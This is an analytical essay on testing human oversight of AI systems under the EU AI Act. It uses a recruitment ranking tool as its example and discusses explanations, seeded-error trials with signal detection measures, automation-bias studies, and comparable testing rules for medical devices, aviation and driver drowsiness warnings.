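The evidence on the usefulness of explanations is mixed, and some of it casts doubt on the idea that adding one makes a system safer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions using a language model's responses. People relied more on a response when it came with an explanation, whether the response was correct or wrong. They relied less on wrong responses when these came with sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself.

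The explanations in that experiment gave supporting details for an answer, not a description of the model's calculations, so the result may not apply to a list of factors beside a score. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had found much the same in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. It made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was right.

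Perhaps the most important result for conformity assessment comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). In a series of experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw a simple formula with the weight of each feature, while others saw only the model's prediction, which was the same for both groups. People who saw a formula with few features were better at working out what the model would predict. But seeing the formula made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

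The formula was the model itself, so it was a perfectly faithful explanation. It helped users predict the output but did not help them spot errors. A display that makes oversight worse could therefore meet a standard that requires explanations to be faithful or users to be able to predict the output. Spotting errors matters more for a high-risk system, because a recruiter can predict that the tool will rank an applicant 300th without noticing that the ranking is wrong.

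Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI across five studies. Overreliance depended on the effort needed to check the AI's answer and on how much people stood to gain from getting it right. For the ranking tool, this suggests that "no forklift licence found", with a link to the page of the CV that lists licences, would help more than "career continuity: −14". The recruiter can see within seconds that the tool overlooked the licence, but can't check the continuity score by reading the CV. However, many hiring decisions, unlike mazes, have no definite solution.

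A provider could test its explanations by giving two groups of recruiters the same applications, one group with explanations and one without. Suppose the group without explanations accepts 80% of the right rankings and 60% of the wrong ones, while the group with explanations accepts 92% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones. If well over half of the rankings are right, the explanations increase the total number of correct decisions, and the recruiters may well say they found them helpful. But the explanations also make recruiters more likely to accept the tool's mistakes. A sensible acceptance criterion would require explanations to reduce the share of wrong rankings that recruiters accept, with a limit on how many right ones they reject.

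### Adequate information or demonstrated understanding?

Whether a provider needs any of this evidence depends on how one reads Article 13. Schnurr argues that information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limits can generally satisfy the duty to make outputs interpretable. He would require simple models or explanation methods only where an analysis of a particular field, such as recruitment, shows a need for them. The article's conditional entries support this reading well. His practical reasons are that the Act covers very different systems, explanation methods have known limitations, and too much detail can reveal trade secrets. Amazon, Microsoft, two national regulators and others gave support or input to the project behind the paper, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's views.

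The opposing view is that a provider must show that deployers actually understand the system. It rests on the unconditional duty in Article 13(1) and on the accompanying recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*. Under that recital, a system should be designed so that deployers can understand how it works and "comprehend its strengths and limitations". On this view, providing accurate information that nobody can follow does not comply.

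The experiments favour Schnurr on one point, because if explanations can make people accept more wrong outputs, requiring them for every high-risk system would be a mistake. But the experiments do not support the argument that supplying information is enough, since information can fail in the same way. Schnurr says the information must be detailed enough for deployers to use the system correctly and interpret its outputs, and he concedes that this is a very abstract benchmark. Whether instructions meet it depends on who reads them, so the provider needs evidence from readers even on his interpretation.

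The demand for understanding can also go too far, because a provider cannot make an employer's staff read anything. Under the most defensible reading, which lies between the two, the provider may choose how to make outputs interpretable, with or without explanations, but should be able to show that typical users interpret them correctly. Testing the instructions with twenty recruiters would provide much of the evidence needed and cost little compared with developing the tool. Explanations need a larger trial, and a provider that cannot show they help people catch mistakes might do better to leave them out and state plainly how often the tool is wrong.

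## Measuring whether human oversight works

A recruiter can fully understand the instructions for an AI hiring tool and still miss a strong applicant whom the tool ranked 300th. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect assessors to address this problem with methods that fall somewhere between checklists and experiments.

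A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer has had adequate training or whether there is a stop button. It is quick and cheap but does not measure whether oversight is effective. An experiment measures this directly. Overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs and override them accurately. However, experiments require people who know how to run user studies, and a result from one setting may not hold in another.

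Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong, as when an auditor ticks "warning displayed" for a banner that nobody reads. It would be better to run an experiment when the risk file relies on recruiters to catch the tool's mistakes.

They also warn that a company can justify almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible. This is much harder if the company set a pass mark before the trial.

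### What effective oversight requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. At the least demanding level, people take over when the system fails. At the next level, they detect its errors. At the most demanding level, they correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone, and the result is better than either people or the system would achieve alone.

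According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, fitting intentions, and self-control, which means being able to choose an action and carry it out. An overseer may lose self-control if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

A trial measures all four conditions at once. If a recruiter leaves a strong applicant in 300th place, testers cannot tell from the score whether the recruiter never opened the file, misread it, was too tired to care, or saw the problem and decided it was safer to agree with the software. Testers can find out more from the logs and by interviewing recruiters afterwards. They need to know the cause to choose a remedy, because a clearer screen will not help a recruiter who is afraid to disagree with the software.

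### A seeded-error test from start to finish

In this illustrative design, the ranking tool recommends inviting or rejecting each applicant, and a recruiter makes the final decision. The provider chooses fifty recruiters to match the people it expects to use the tool, including some from small firms. Each recruiter reviews 200 applications, and the tool's recommendation is wrong for ten of them. In total, the recruiters see 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 (5%) are wrong.

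The testers first need to know the right answers. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, in which the tester establishes the answer independently, keeps a verified reference, and only then introduces one known change. For the ranking tool, three experienced recruiters could judge every application without seeing the tool's output, and the testers could keep only the applications on which all three agree. This leaves out borderline applicants, so the test will be somewhat easier than real work.

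The best errors to plant are ones the tool actually makes. The provider should already have examples from its accuracy tests, and errors invented by its staff are likely to be too obvious. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a summary that leaves out an applicant's forklift licence. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewing systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. People may well have the same difficulty, since an omission leaves nothing on the screen that looks wrong.

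The testers place the errors at random and do not tell the recruiters about them until afterwards. They also set a realistic pace of two minutes per file, so 200 files take each recruiter nearly seven hours, a full working day. A twenty-minute session would cost less but would miss the effects of fatigue and boredom. *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

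The testers must then define what counts as catching an error. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) distinguishes how carefully people think they checked, what checking they visibly did, and whether they fixed the planted error. Only the fix should count toward an acceptance criterion. For example, a recruiter has caught a wrongful rejection if the applicant is on the interview list at the end of the day, but not if the recruiter only opened the file and moved on.

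A comparison group of recruiters should judge the same applications without the tool. If they also reject the strong applicant, the application is hard to judge, and automation bias need not be the cause. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, describes a narrower measure of the bias, which counts the correct first judgements that people abandon after seeing a wrong output. Recruiters would have to decide before they saw the ranking, which few would do at work, so this measure suits a side experiment better than the main test.

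*Known Good, Known Bad* compares results on the same task under neutral instructions and under an explicit request to look for errors. If recruiters find most of the errors when asked to look but few otherwise, they have the knowledge but are not paying attention.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The test has to count both the planted errors that the recruiters catch and how many of the other 9,500 recommendations they wrongly override. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they report a problem.

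In this theory, every output gives the overseer some impression that it is wrong. Wrong outputs tend to give a stronger impression than correct ones, but the two overlap. The overseer overrides an output when the impression passes a certain threshold. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer overrides. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well the overseer tells them apart:

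d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. An overseer who overrides correct and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of 0.

Suppose the fifty recruiters catch 60% of the errors and override 4% of the correct recommendations. Then z(0.60) is 0.25, z(0.04) is −1.75, and d′ is about 2.0, so the recruiters can clearly tell good recommendations from bad ones. They correct 300 of the 500 errors and miss 200, but they also turn 380 of the 9,500 correct recommendations into wrong decisions. The employer ends up with 580 errors, compared with 500 without any oversight.

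| | H | F | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0% | 0% | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| The fifty recruiters | 60% | 4% | 200 | 380 | 580 |
| Recruiters with the same d′ who override less | 37.4% | 1% | 313 | 95 | 408 |

The recruiters in the last row catch far fewer errors, but they are the only ones who improve on the tool. A standard requiring overseers to catch at least half of the errors would fail them and pass the group that makes the results worse. A minimum d′ would not distinguish the two groups either, because they have the same d′ and differ only in their threshold.

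Oversight reduces the number of errors only if the ratio of H to F is larger than the ratio of correct to wrong outputs. With 5% of outputs wrong, the ratio of H to F must exceed 19 to 1. The fifty recruiters' ratio is 15 to 1, so their oversight does not reduce errors. If 10% of outputs were wrong, the ratio would only need to exceed 9 to 1, and the same behaviour would cut the errors from 1,000 to 760.

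This treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If most of the 380 needless overrides only lead to an extra interview, an employer may gladly accept them to give 300 good applicants a chance they would otherwise have lost. The fifty recruiters do more good than harm if a missed error counts for at least 1.27 times as much as an introduced one. A sensible acceptance criterion would compare the total harm with and without oversight, using weights fixed in advance. The standard should set these weights, or at least limit the provider's choice, because a provider that chose them after the trial could make almost any result look good.

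A standard would also have to define "hit" and "false alarm". In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means that a person accepted correct advice and a false alarm means that the person accepted incorrect advice, so someone who always follows the AI gets the highest possible hit rate. The standard would also need a rule for perfect scores, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measures whether people can tell AI from humans, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of chances, so ten hits out of ten count as 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

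### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a standard required the provider to show, with 95% confidence, that overseers miss fewer than 10% of errors. The smallest test that could show this has 29 seeded errors and allows no misses. Overseers who miss 10% of errors would have a 4.7% chance (0.9 to the power of 29) of catching all 29, which is below the 5% that 95% confidence allows. With 28 errors, their chance of catching them all would be 5.2%.

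Without seeding, the testers would need about 2,900 cases to get 29 errors if 1% of outputs are wrong, or 97 hours of reading at two minutes per case. They would also have to check all 2,900 outputs themselves to know which were wrong. With one seeded error in every twenty outputs, 580 cases are enough.

A test this small would often fail good overseers. A team that misses only 5% of errors would catch all 29 less than a quarter of the time. If the standard allowed one miss, the test would need 46 errors, and the same team would still pass only about a third of the time. A provider with good overseers would do better to pay for a larger trial.

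These numbers also hold only if each catch is independent of the others, which is untrue when one recruiter reviews many errors. If nine in ten recruiters catch every error and one in ten catches none, recruiters as a whole miss 10%. When 29 recruiters each review one error, the chance of a perfect score is 4.7%, as before. When three recruiters share the 29 errors, the chance is 73%, because they get a perfect score unless at least one of the three is a recruiter who catches none.

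A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of errors by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per overseer and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar each overseer's results are to one another. With ten errors per overseer and a ρ of 0.2, the 29 errors become about 80.

Some errors are also much harder to catch than others. In the programming trial by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed the hidden error in one task 8% of the time and in another 75% of the time. A provider could pass easily by planting 80 errors of the second kind. The standard should require a range of error types and a result for each, because a good average can hide one type that almost everybody misses.

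### How planted errors change the people looking for them

A test with many errors makes people more suspicious than they would be at work. Researchers know this effect best from airport security, where screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons that are almost never there. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. They also raise fewer false alarms and decide more quickly that nothing is there. *XRIndex*, a paper on a screening test for baggage inspectors, adds that rare targets appear to change people's threshold for reporting a target but not d′, which measures how well they distinguish images with targets from those without.

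The share of errors in a trial can greatly affect the result. If half of the recommendations are wrong, recruiters with a d′ of 2.0 and a threshold midway between correct and wrong recommendations would catch 84% of the errors and wrongly override 16% of the correct recommendations. At work, where errors are rare, the same recruiters might catch 60% and wrongly override 4%, with no change in their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. The provider could still put "84% of errors detected" in its technical documentation. The size of the shift is uncertain because reading CVs differs from searching X-ray images, but a standard should at least require the provider to report the share of errors in the trial and keep it close to the share at work.

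The order of the errors also matters. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task without errors came between the visible failure and the hidden error. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only six people. If the pattern holds, one obvious error keeps people alert for the next task and not much longer, and a tester who put an obvious error before every hidden one would overstate how well people catch hidden errors.

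Airports use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. This makes targets less rare and gives screeners regular feedback, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the system immediately tells screeners when a threat they have detected was fictional, and screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

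A ranking tool could do the same by mixing a few fictional applicants into each real list. AESIA confines its forced-error mode to test environments because a planted error could harm a patient, but nobody loses a job if a recruiter rejects a fictional applicant. The tool would have to identify the fictional applicants before the recruiter arranged an interview. This would help conformity assessment because recruiters would encounter planted errors both in the trial and at work, making the trial a better guide to what happens later. The provider would then have to ship the tool with the function switched on and state in the instructions for use that employers must leave it on.

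### What trials of overseers have found

In the most recent trial, from October 2026, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people write short Python programs with an AI coding agent. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had an error that the checks did not reveal in two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. People fixed 10 of 36 hidden errors (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second, after they had seen how their first three programs turned out. Either this feedback or practice may have helped, but the trial could not separate their effects because it had no group without feedback.

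In 34 of the 43 cases in which people missed the hidden error, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Their eye movements and heart rate did not reliably show when they had missed it either. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. An employer could therefore treat very short review times in the logs as a warning sign, though a long review is not necessarily careful. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same is true of recruitment, a provider should select test participants by their hiring experience rather than by how much they use AI.

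In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies on how people check the work of AI agents. They designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A provider that measured only speed or user satisfaction would have concluded that the interface improved oversight.

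*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested people in a situation close to the recruiter's. In the study, 528 people in the United States chose three of five candidates for interview, with four minutes to read all the CVs. Four of the candidates were similarly qualified, two of them White and two either Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth lacked the qualifications and served as an attention check. Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, people showed no significant preference by race. When a simulated AI recommended only White candidates for well-paid jobs, people favoured White candidates about 90% of the time, and they favoured the other candidates about as often when it recommended only those. When the recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's rates.

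In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor, so a questionnaire about trust in the tool would be a weak substitute for observing decisions. The participants came from an online panel and most were not professional recruiters, so the result is limited evidence about trained staff, although hiring experience made no detectable difference within the sample.

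To test a possible remedy, the same experiment had some participants take an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, before they chose candidates. Their choices went against racial stereotypes up to 13% more often. Task order had a statistically significant effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so the finding warrants further research but doesn't support a requirement.

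Flawed AI advice can also worsen doctors' diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in the summer of 2025. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered only sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered some flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, so the drop was probably larger in the three with planted errors.

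All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had it, but it does show that such training is not enough. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but this matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, and a newer model's mistakes may be at least as persuasive.

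The European Commission's research service ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that involved repaying a loan, and the professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well. One group decided alone (460 people), another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality (474), and the third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans (477). The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

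The professionals followed the fair and the generic AI equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The AIs still affected whom they chose. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, but this preference disappeared among those using the fair AI, and those using the generic AI discriminated against women. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

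Gaudeul and colleagues call the behaviour they saw algorithm aversion, which is the opposite of automation bias. This makes the result more worrying for an assessor, because logs full of overrides would look like active oversight. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Putting the company first is a problem of intentions, which a laboratory trial will miss if the recruiters in it have no employer to please.

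A seeded-error test should probably begin with a run of correct outputs, because recruiters who have used a tool for months will have seen it be right many times. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment that began this way. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. These percentages do not carry over directly to practice, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in most products on sale.

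### Cost, context, fairness and expiry

Langer and colleagues worry that such tests would place an undue burden on providers. The trial with fifty recruiters would take fifty working days, or about €15,000 if a recruiter's day costs €300, plus the work of preparing the files and analysing the results. Online trials cost less. Wilson and colleagues paid each of the 575 people they recruited $8.65, about $5,000 in total, before platform fees and staff time. These sums are modest for a company that sells a recruitment tool across the EU, though a start-up may find them harder to bear. A trial with surgeons or air traffic controllers would cost much more.

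The first trial can also be small, because it takes far fewer cases to show that oversight is failing badly than to show that it works very well. If ten recruiters miss 60 of 100 planted errors, the provider can conclude that the oversight is not working without testing 2,900 cases. It can then change the tool and run the larger trial on a version that has a chance of passing.

A stronger objection is that results depend on context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary by task, interface and accountability. Trial results also vary. Participants in one hiring experiment copied a biased AI almost exactly, while those in another often ignored the AI. So no provider can take a catch rate from the literature and apply it to its own product. This is a reason to test each product, because a checklist has the same weakness and hides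 it. An auditor who ticks "adequate training" also assumes that what worked elsewhere will work here. A provider cannot test every workplace, but it can test under the hardest conditions it is willing to support, such as an inexperienced recruiter with one minute per file, and state that limit in the instructions for use.

Unfairness is harder to plant in a test than an error such as a missed forklift licence. Langer and colleagues point out that a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so there may be no agreed answer to test against for a single applicant. The two hiring experiments measured patterns in people's choices, which avoided the need to judge whether any individual choice was unfair. Wilson and colleagues used equally qualified candidates and measured how far a biased AI shifted people's choices, while Gaudeul and colleagues compared people who had an AI with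 people who did not. An acceptance criterion could likewise limit how much of a bias deliberately built into a test version of the tool reaches the recruiters' final decisions.

This works only for biases that everyone agrees are wrong, such as a preference for one race among equally qualified candidates. It cannot settle whether a tool should aim for equal selection rates or equal error rates, which is a legal and political choice. Even attentive recruiters may also be unable to see a bias, because each handles only a few of the affected files. *Keeping an Eye on AI* assigns group fairness monitoring to a separate layer of oversight, which uses data from many decisions over days or weeks. Testing that layer would require giving overseers the combined figures and checking whether they notice the problem.

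Finally, trial results can become outdated, and Langer and colleagues ask whether providers would have to repeat their trials after every system update or change of personnel. A provider would not need to repeat them for every update, because it could run the new version on the old test files, without recruiters, and compare the errors. If the screen is the same and the tool makes the same kinds of mistakes about as often, the old trial remains reasonable evidence. If the new version makes different kinds of mistakes, or explains them more persuasively, the provider has to test recruiters again.

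An update that makes the tool more accurate can also invalidate an earlier test result. Suppose a new version gets only 1% of recommendations wrong, and recruiters still catch 60% of the errors and wrongly override 4% of the correct recommendations. Out of 10,000 recommendations, they correct 60 of the 100 errors but introduce 396 new ones, leaving 436 errors, compared with 100 from the tool alone. The recruiters may learn to override less often as the tool improves, but the provider cannot know this without testing them again.

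## How medical device, aviation and vehicle rules test human use

Manufacturers of medical devices, aeroplanes and cars already run trials with people to get some of their products approved, so a trial with recruiters would have precedents. There are fewer precedents for giving such a trial a pass mark. Of the three sets of rules, only the one for cars contains a numerical threshold, and it applies to how well the car detects a drowsy driver, not to what the driver does next.

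### Medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risks of use error, such as a nurse entering a patient's weight in pounds when the device expects kilograms. Manufacturers can do this by following IEC 62366-1, an international standard that sets out a process for analysing, developing and evaluating a device's usability "as it relates to safety" (IEC, 2020). The manufacturer describes the intended users, identifies situations in which a mistake could cause harm, and selects some of those situations to test in a final trial called the summative evaluation.

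A 2020 amendment removed acceptance criteria from the clause on planning this trial, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL. Manufacturers now define correct use for each situation and gather objective evidence that the remaining risk from use errors is acceptable, but they don't have to set a maximum number of errors.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more detail in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which is not binding but sets out what the regulator expects. A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. Participants should perform every critical task on the final version of the device under realistic conditions, and the manufacturer should define success for each task beforehand. The trial should include at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, and the manufacturer's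 own employees should not normally take part. If the same minimum applied to the ranking tool, its provider might need 15 specialist recruiters and 15 office managers who hire someone once a year.

The guidance also rules out some easy ways to pass. Participants should get only the training real users would get, and the trial should take place some time afterward because people forget what they learn. They may read the instructions, but nobody should tell them to. A manufacturer that sees serious errors in the trial cannot simply promise clearer instructions or more training, because the FDA wants test data showing that the change works. Under the same rule, a provider that added a banner reading "Please review all candidates carefully" would have to show that recruiters then reviewed them.

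The FDA judges a device by the causes and possible harm of use errors, not by the error rate. Observers watch participants use the device, interview them afterwards and look for the cause of each error or near miss. The trial should reveal no errors that could cause serious harm and that a better user interface could prevent or make less likely. If serious errors persist, the manufacturer must show that it cannot practicably reduce them further and that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line still connected to the patient, and two others say the screen confused them. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the trial, and nobody makes the mistake.

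The minimum of 15 people draws on a 2003 study in which 60 people used software. Samples of 15 of them found 97% of its known problems on average, and never fewer than 90%. But finding problems is easier than measuring how often they occur. If one user in ten makes an error, there is about a 21% chance that nobody in a trial of 15 people will make it.

The FDA can also accept errors that people make knowingly. In another example, several participants skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger to test their blood glucose. They have read the warning but say "that's just not how I do it". The FDA considers the remaining risk acceptable because a redesign would probably not change the habit and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk of infection. A provider could try the same argument for recruiters who know they should open every file and don't, but it would be much weaker because the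 recruiter's review is itself the safeguard.

Slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explain why the FDA rejects numerical targets for usability. A target might require 90% of first-time users to program an infusion pump in under five minutes. Some manufacturers "tried to game the system" by claiming to beat such targets without explaining the risk from the failures they had observed.

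This is a good objection to a pass mark for human oversight. A provider could report that recruiters caught 84% of the planted errors without describing the ones they missed, even if most of those concerned applicants with career breaks. A standard could prevent this by requiring an explanation of the misses as well as the figure. It should still require the figure because an AI provider relies on overseers to catch the errors it could not remove, and the value of that safeguard depends on how often they succeed. An infusion pump maker, by contrast, can often remove the cause of an error, for example by fitting connectors that cannot go into the wrong port.

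### Aeroplanes

The aviation rule closest to Article 14 is CS 25.1302, in *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Large Aeroplanes (CS-25)* (2023), published by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. It requires flight deck equipment to behave predictably, allow trained crews to intervene and, as far as practicable, enable them to manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. The rule assumes that crews act in good faith, and its requirement on managing errors does not cover skill-related errors in manual flying.

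The binding duty comes from Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's general law on aviation safety. EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2023/021/R* (2023) describes the certification specifications and the accompanying "acceptable means of compliance" as non-binding standards for showing compliance with that law. FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) introduced a US counterpart, which requires designs that minimise crew errors and help crews detect and manage the ones they make.

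EASA lists seven ways to show compliance, ranging from a statement that the equipment resembles approved equipment to simulation and flight tests. Equipment that is new, complex or closely tied to other systems needs more scrutiny. EASA also limits what a manufacturer can prove on paper, since analysis "cannot be used to assess complex cognitive issues". It says manufacturers should not use bench or ground tests for this either. By EASA's reasoning, a review of the provider's documents could not settle whether a recruiter will notice that a plausible ranking is wrong, since that is surely a complex cognitive issue.

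For the equipment that needs the most scrutiny, EASA recommends trials in which crews fly realistic scenarios, usually in a simulator. The scenario might include a system failure, bad weather or a request from air traffic control, and the crew must not know the details in advance. People differ too much for one crew member ever to be enough, so a trial usually involves three to five, sometimes including EASA's own.

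Observers record errors, hesitation and unexpected ways of doing a task, then interview the crew. EASA does not accept questionnaires alone, because crews are not aware of all their errors. Similarly, programmers in the trial by Dissanayake and colleagues were usually confident when they had missed a hidden error. EASA also expects several rounds of trials during development and generally considers a single trial at the end insufficient.

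These trials have no pass mark, as EASA does not consider criteria for error frequency feasible and knows of no validated method that reliably predicts how likely crew errors are. Instead, the manufacturer analyses each problem, including whether the crew noticed and recovered, and decides whether to improve the design, change procedures or training, or take no action. Even a trial without errors proves little by itself, because the scenarios may have been too easy.

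A trial with five pilots can show that a display is confusing, but not how often crews will misread it, so the result depends heavily on expert judgement. This is less of a weakness in aviation because EASA's specialists can take part in the trials and examine the reports. The maker of a recruitment tool assessed under internal control would judge its own trial, so it needs a more definite pass rule than an aeroplane manufacturer does.

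EASA's objection to error rates is also weaker against seeded-error tests. Nobody can predict how many errors pilots will make, but in a seeded-error test the tester sets the number of errors beforehand.

According to EASA's explanatory notes, designs known to contribute to crew errors sometimes gained approval in the past on the grounds that training or procedures would reduce the risk. EASA now says that this can often be inappropriate. This warning also applies to rules on measures that deployers carry out, since a provider that leaves a misleading screen unchanged and tells employers to train their recruiters is relying on much the same argument.

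### Drowsiness warnings in cars

EU law requires cars, vans, buses and lorries that can go faster than 70 km/h to have a system that warns drowsy drivers. Many of these systems check the driver's steering for signs of fatigue, according to *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring* by the transport research company TRL. The European Commission set out the test for these systems in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021).

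The Commission concluded that no machine could reproduce a drowsy driver well enough to test these systems fully, so manufacturers have to use people. A later EU rule on distraction warnings allows a test driver to act distracted, according to a text published by the Council of the European Union. Automation bias is more like drowsiness than distraction, because having a tester pretend to follow every recommendation does not show how many real recruiters would.

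The test needs at least ten participants who did not help develop the system. They drive in a simulator, or on a road with a safety backup such as a second driver. About every five minutes, they rate their sleepiness on a nine-point scale. The system has to warn them by level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". The Commission recommends muting the warnings so that they don't wake the participants, and recording the times when the system would have given them.

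The manufacturer then calculates each participant's sensitivity, the share of drowsy episodes that the system detected. The system passes if the average sensitivity is above 40%, or if the lower end of a 90% confidence interval is above 20%. For tests on an open road, the thresholds are 35% and 17.5%. The Commission prefers the second criterion because it offers more assurance that the system works for nearly all drivers.

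For example, suppose that ten people each become drowsy once in a simulator. A system must detect at least five of them to pass, though four would be enough on an open road. With so few people, a system that detects only 30% of drowsy drivers in the long run would pass this simulator test by chance about 15% of the time.

The thresholds are low because the Commission wanted them to be "realistic and attainable" for a fairly new technology, so a driver who is falling asleep may well get no warning. The acceptance criteria also set no limit on false alarms. A system that sounded a warning every few minutes would meet the threshold, although the regulation separately requires a design that avoids or minimises errors. The test also cannot show whether drivers respond to the warnings, because the warnings are usually silent.

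The data-handling rules are better than the threshold. Manufacturers may not exclude a participant because the system failed to detect that person's drowsiness, and they must document any data they discard. An independent technical service checks the report and can ask for the raw data. It also runs at least one test itself, although the manufacturer proposes the protocol. A standard on human oversight could adopt the data-handling rules almost word for word.

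| | Medical devices | Large aeroplanes | Drowsiness warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Reduce risks from use error | Enable trained crews to work safely and manage errors | Detect and warn drowsy drivers |
| Trial | Users perform all critical tasks | Crews fly realistic scenarios | People drive until they become drowsy |
| Participants | At least 15 per user group, under the US guidance | Usually three to five crew members | At least ten |
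| Pass rule | No serious use errors that a redesign could reduce, and acceptable remaining risk | Expert analysis of each problem | Average sensitivity above 40%, or lower bound above 20% |
| Main weakness | Does not measure how often errors occur | Very few participants and no fixed pass rule | Ignores false alarms and drivers' responses |

### What could carry over to AI oversight

Critical tasks would suit the ranking tool. Its overseers have to notice a wrongly rejected applicant, restore that applicant before the rejection email goes out, and stop the emails if the whole ranking is wrong. The provider would have to test these tasks, but not minor ones such as changing the screen colours. This would keep the trial affordable, and an assessor could compare the list of tasks with the provider's risk file.

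Standards under the AI Act can just as easily require success to be defined before the trial. The FDA expects this for every task, even though it sets no numerical pass mark. A committee that could not agree on a threshold could therefore still require providers to state in advance what a recruiter must do with each planted error.

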